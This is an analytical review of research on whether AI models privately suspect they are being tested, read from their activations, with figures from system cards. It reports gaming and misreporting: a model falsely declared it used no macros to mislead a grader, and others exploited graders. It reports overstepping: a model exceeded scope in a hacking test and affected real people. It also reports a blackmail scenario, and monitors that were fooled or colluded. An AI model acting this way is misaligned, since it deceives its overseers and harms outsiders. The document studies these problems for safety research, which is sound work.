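One of Anthropic's safety tests examines whether a model will blackmail an engineer after learning that he plans to replace it and is having an affair. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 chose not to, and its written reasoning contained no hint that it suspected a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their natural-language autoencoder to describe the model's activations during this run in words. One description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

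To measure how common this is, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had a second model check the 50 corresponding descriptions for references to a test. They counted a transcript as showing suspicion if at least one description contained such a reference. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the second model on 97% of them.

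They applied the method to 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of ability. On ten of them, the descriptions showed suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts, but the model never voiced suspicion on seven of those ten. It voiced suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts only on the blackmail test.

The 5% line is rough. It comes from 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using Claude for programming, of which the method flagged two. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the method had picked up the subject of the conversation. With so few transcripts, the true false alarm rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. Small errors also add up because the method checks 50 tokens in each transcript. If it wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, independently of the others, it would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts.

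The method also misses suspicion. On the blackmail test, it found less suspicion than the model openly expressed, partly because it sampled only 50 tokens from a response thousands of tokens long. But even when the model said it suspected a test, the descriptions of the tokens right beside that statement didn't mention a test.

### Checking the descriptions

Because nobody can directly verify whether Opus suspected a test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made changes that should raise or lower its suspicion, then checked whether their measure rose or fell accordingly.

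As a first check, the researchers compared the evaluations with real use, where they found less suspicion than in many of the evaluations. For the second, they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, for example by turning a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone who had just made a compound and wanted help identifying it. The measure of suspicion fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the changes were small enough to be due to chance.

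In the third check, the researchers intervened on the model's activations. They took the difference between activations on a prompt saying that the model was being tested and activations on a matching prompt that didn't say so. Adding this difference to the model's activations raised measured suspicion on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting the difference lowered suspicion.

This is reasonable evidence that the descriptions track something related to tests. The third check is the weakest, because if we add a direction for "test" to some activations, a tool that reads activations well should report a test whether or not the model believes it is being tested. The realistic rewrites avoid this problem, but they also removed the usual format of a benchmark question, which a model can recognise without concluding that somebody is testing it now. Some of the descriptions that counted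 as suspicion only named the genre of the text, such as "2024 LLM evaluation/benchmark context".

The researchers claim only that the measure and the model's suspicion rise and fall together. A score of 20% doesn't mean the model thinks there is a 20% chance of a test.

They acknowledge that asking the model afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation might also work. They prefer activations because the question could prompt the model to connect clues it hadn't already connected, and because a deceptive model might lie. Both are good reasons, but comparing the two methods on the same transcripts would show how much the activations add.

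### Figures from Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic now includes such readings in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, reports that the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests. The card also breaks the results down by turn:

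| Suspicion of a test | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None found | 83.0% |
| Unclear from activations | 9.4% |
| In activations only | 6.5% |
| In words only | 0.8% |
| In both | 0.3% |

The model voiced suspicion that it was being tested in 1.1% of turns, and its activations indicated suspicion in another 6.5%. That is a large addition if the readings are right. But the internal method clearly detected suspicion in only about a quarter of the turns where the model voiced it (0.3 of 1.1 percentage points). Since it misses so many openly stated cases, its failure to detect suspicion is poor evidence that the model suspected nothing.

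By November 2026, Anthropic was making a stronger claim about Claude Mythos 5.2, linking its awareness of a test to particular choices it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains the method. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings support such a link. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. We can't compare these figures with the 29% for Mythos Preview, because that measure didn't require a link to a choice.

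According to the post, the card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, and the criticism seems fair. Saying that suspicion shaped a choice is a causal claim, and in the CHIVE experiments descriptions of activations almost never revealed what had caused a behaviour. A judge who sees suspicion in the activations and a cautious action in the transcript may infer that one caused the other because that explanation is plausible.

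Digital Applied (2026), summarising the card for Fable 5, reports that readings from training showed hidden awareness of grading in about 24% of episodes in programming tasks where cheating the grader was a particular risk. In 6% of episodes, the model was actively exploiting the grader. The awareness mostly affected how the model presented its work, with more hedging and displays of openness, rather than the code. The readings could change how we interpret a transcript, since a remark that looks candid may be meant to impress a grader.

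Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give an example from Mythos Preview's training. The model was told not to use macros, but it used one and added a line to its program declaring that it had used none. Anyone who read the program could see that this was false. The descriptions of the model's activations also indicated that it was thinking about a grader and saw the line as a way to mislead the grader.

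### Changing the suspicion

The most direct way to find out whether a model's suspicion matters is to suppress it in the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes such an experiment from the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card. Anthropic's researchers found features that had become more prominent during alignment training and suppressed some of them. When they suppressed one for "fake or suspicious content", the model mentioned tests much less and misbehaved more.

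Anthropic also suppressed representations of testing in Mythos Preview. According to *Claude Mythos Preview hides its reasoning*, the model then became somewhat more deceptive and more cooperative with misuse. The changes were consistent but not dramatic.

These experiments measure what the model does when its suspicion is weaker, which neither the transcript nor a description of the activations can show. They suggest that test results make these models look slightly better behaved than they are. However, suppressing a feature may change more than the model's beliefs about tests. A feature for suspicious content might also help a model notice that a user has harmful intentions, and without it the model would cooperate with misuse more often even if suspecting a test had no effect on its behaviour. To rule this out, researchers could suppress other features that make a model wary but have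 nothing to do with tests, and see whether its behaviour gets worse by as much. They could also make the tests more realistic and check that this changes the model's behaviour in the same direction.

A smaller experiment shows how specific an intervention can be. Opus 4.6 always gave an odd number when asked for one. When the system prompt included a formula that rewarded even numbers, it almost always gave an even number instead, without mentioning the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a description of its activations, changed "reward" to "penalty", converted both versions back into activations and added the difference at a single token of the prompt. Opus then gave odd numbers more often than after a random change. Comparing prompts with and without the formula had already shown that the reward affected the answers. The intervention added evidence that the description had captured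 how the model interpreted the formula. However, the effect was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the original behaviour through Anthropic's public service.

A behavioural alternative is to make tests that a model can't distinguish from real use. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* (2026) proposes taking real conversations, removing identifying details, and having the new model continue them. This should arouse little suspicion, but ordinary conversations seldom give a model the chance to do something catastrophic. Using activations doesn't remove the difficulty either, because researchers also need data from real use to validate a probe for suspicion, as *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* points out.

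### Whether the evidence has to be behavioural

Even if the readings accurately indicate that a model is dangerous, somebody still has to persuade a company to act. In Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt argues that internal evidence alone probably won't be enough.

Greenblatt imagines a very well-tested tool that predicts the consequences of an AI's actions from its internals. The tool indicates that an action would be disastrous and that this is probably not an accident, but people can't see how the action would cause harm, even after an explanation. He doubts that the people in charge would take drastic and expensive measures on that basis. He has the same doubt about a deception probe that responds more strongly when researchers give the model a fake chance to escape. To justify such measures, the evidence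 would have to rest at least partly on behaviour that many people can understand.

This is a prediction about what will persuade people. It differs from the argument that every reading rests on behaviour, because a reading could be correct and well calibrated and still persuade nobody. Greenblatt offers little evidence for the prediction beyond the thought experiment, but Anthropic's conduct in 2026 fits it fairly well. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a hacking test in which Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In September, Anthropic raised its assessment of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. The readings from Mythos Preview had a smaller role. Anthropic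 considered the 29% low enough that, together with other evidence, it understood the model reasonably well.

Greenblatt accepts that internals can lead researchers to behavioural evidence. If a probe responds strongly in some situation, they can look for a similar situation in which the model does something plainly wrong. They would have to be careful, because with enough searching they could probably find an input that makes any model look bad. Such a search addresses much of his worry when the harm is understandable but hard to find, though it doesn't help when the harmful action is too complicated for anyone to recognise.

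He also allows that a reading of a model's activations could be enough if behaviour directly supported it, for instance if malign reasoning decoded from the activations also predicted what the model did. People might come to trust such a tool after it had been right many times, as doctors trust a brain recording that shows a seizure in a patient who is lying still. That record would have to come from real models, and most successes so far involve models that researchers trained to misbehave.

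### The case for relying on internals

The Deception Team at the safety research organisation FAR.AI (2026) is more hopeful. In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, the team argues that we can't trust tests of a model's alignment unless we can tell when it is deceiving us, and that monitors which only read its outputs aren't enough to detect deception.

Part of the problem is finding a monitor that is both capable and trustworthy. To show that a powerful monitor may be untrustworthy, the team built a model that judges the safety of other models' answers accurately, but always approves its own answers when they help with biological weapons. It recognises its own answers without any label. To show that a trustworthy monitor may be too weak, they built a model that writes a program to pass one particular test and then persuades a weaker monitor to accept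 it. A linear probe cannot be persuaded by argument.

Their other argument is that a model with a secret goal may leave no evidence of it in its outputs. Their example is less convincing than the argument. They trained a model to use the word "incidentally" in every answer about physics and to deny that it does so. Asking the model about the habit doesn't reveal it, but an auditor could find it without looking inside the model by comparing its answers about physics with its other answers.

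The case for probes assumes that a strategic liar has to keep track of the truth and of its own deception, so its activations should represent both. This is plausible for a model that maintains a cover story across many situations, but less clear for one that only acts more carefully when it suspects a test. The second model's statements could all be true, so a lie detector might have nothing to detect. An auditor could ask the model whether it would have acted the same way outside a test, but it may lack the information to answer correctly.

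Probes might also stop working if training taught models to hide information from them. The team expects hiding information from a probe to be harder than fooling a monitor that reads text, because models depend on their existing representations and ordinary training puts less pressure on activations than on outputs. They accept that a probe may fail on unfamiliar kinds of deception, and they say that deploying an untrusted model with a lie detector as the only protection would be risky. So they disagree with Greenblatt mainly about where research effort should go.

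### Three uses of a reading

How much validation a reading needs depends on its use. It needs the least when researchers use it only as a lead for further experiments. If the activations suggest suspicion in 29% of transcripts, researchers can make those scenarios more realistic, run them again and see whether the model behaves worse. A false lead only wastes their time. The tool just has to turn up more real problems for the same effort than reading the transcripts or picking some at random would, which is easy to test.

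Researchers can also use a reading as *corroboration* when they have seen a behaviour and want to choose between explanations of it. Suppose a model refuses to blackmail Kyle, and we think it equally likely that it refused on principle or because it suspected a test. If a tool flags 60% of refusals caused by suspicion and 20% of refusals on principle, a flag raises the probability of suspicion from 50% to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 75%. If the tool flags both kinds equally often, perhaps because it only detects that the scenario looks artificial, a flag leaves the probability at 50%. Researchers therefore need to know how often the tool flags each kind of case, which they can estimate from cases where changing the prompt has shown whether suspicion caused the behaviour.

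It also helps to have a second internal method that works differently. In one of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tests, Opus 4.6 used a calculator rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and that ideas of deception appeared only as it gave its answer, so it probably hadn't planned to deceive. Another method, which traces how features influence an output, confirmed that the model had relied mainly on its own earlier calculation, but didn't show whether it meant to hide the discrepancy.

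A company needs far more evidence to base a decision, such as withdrawing a model, on a reading alone. To be 95% confident that the tool gives fewer than one false alarm per thousand harmless cases, researchers would have to test it on about 3,000 separate harmless cases that resemble real use and get no false alarms. They would also need to show that it works on misbehaviour that nobody planted, and that it still works after further training. If the company instead wanted to treat a lack of suspicion as proof that its tests were valid, it would need to know how often the tool misses suspicion, and the results for Mythos Preview are discouraging on that point. None of the readings described here has passed tests this strict. A company could reasonably monitor a model more closely because of a much less reliable reading, since a mistake would do little harm.
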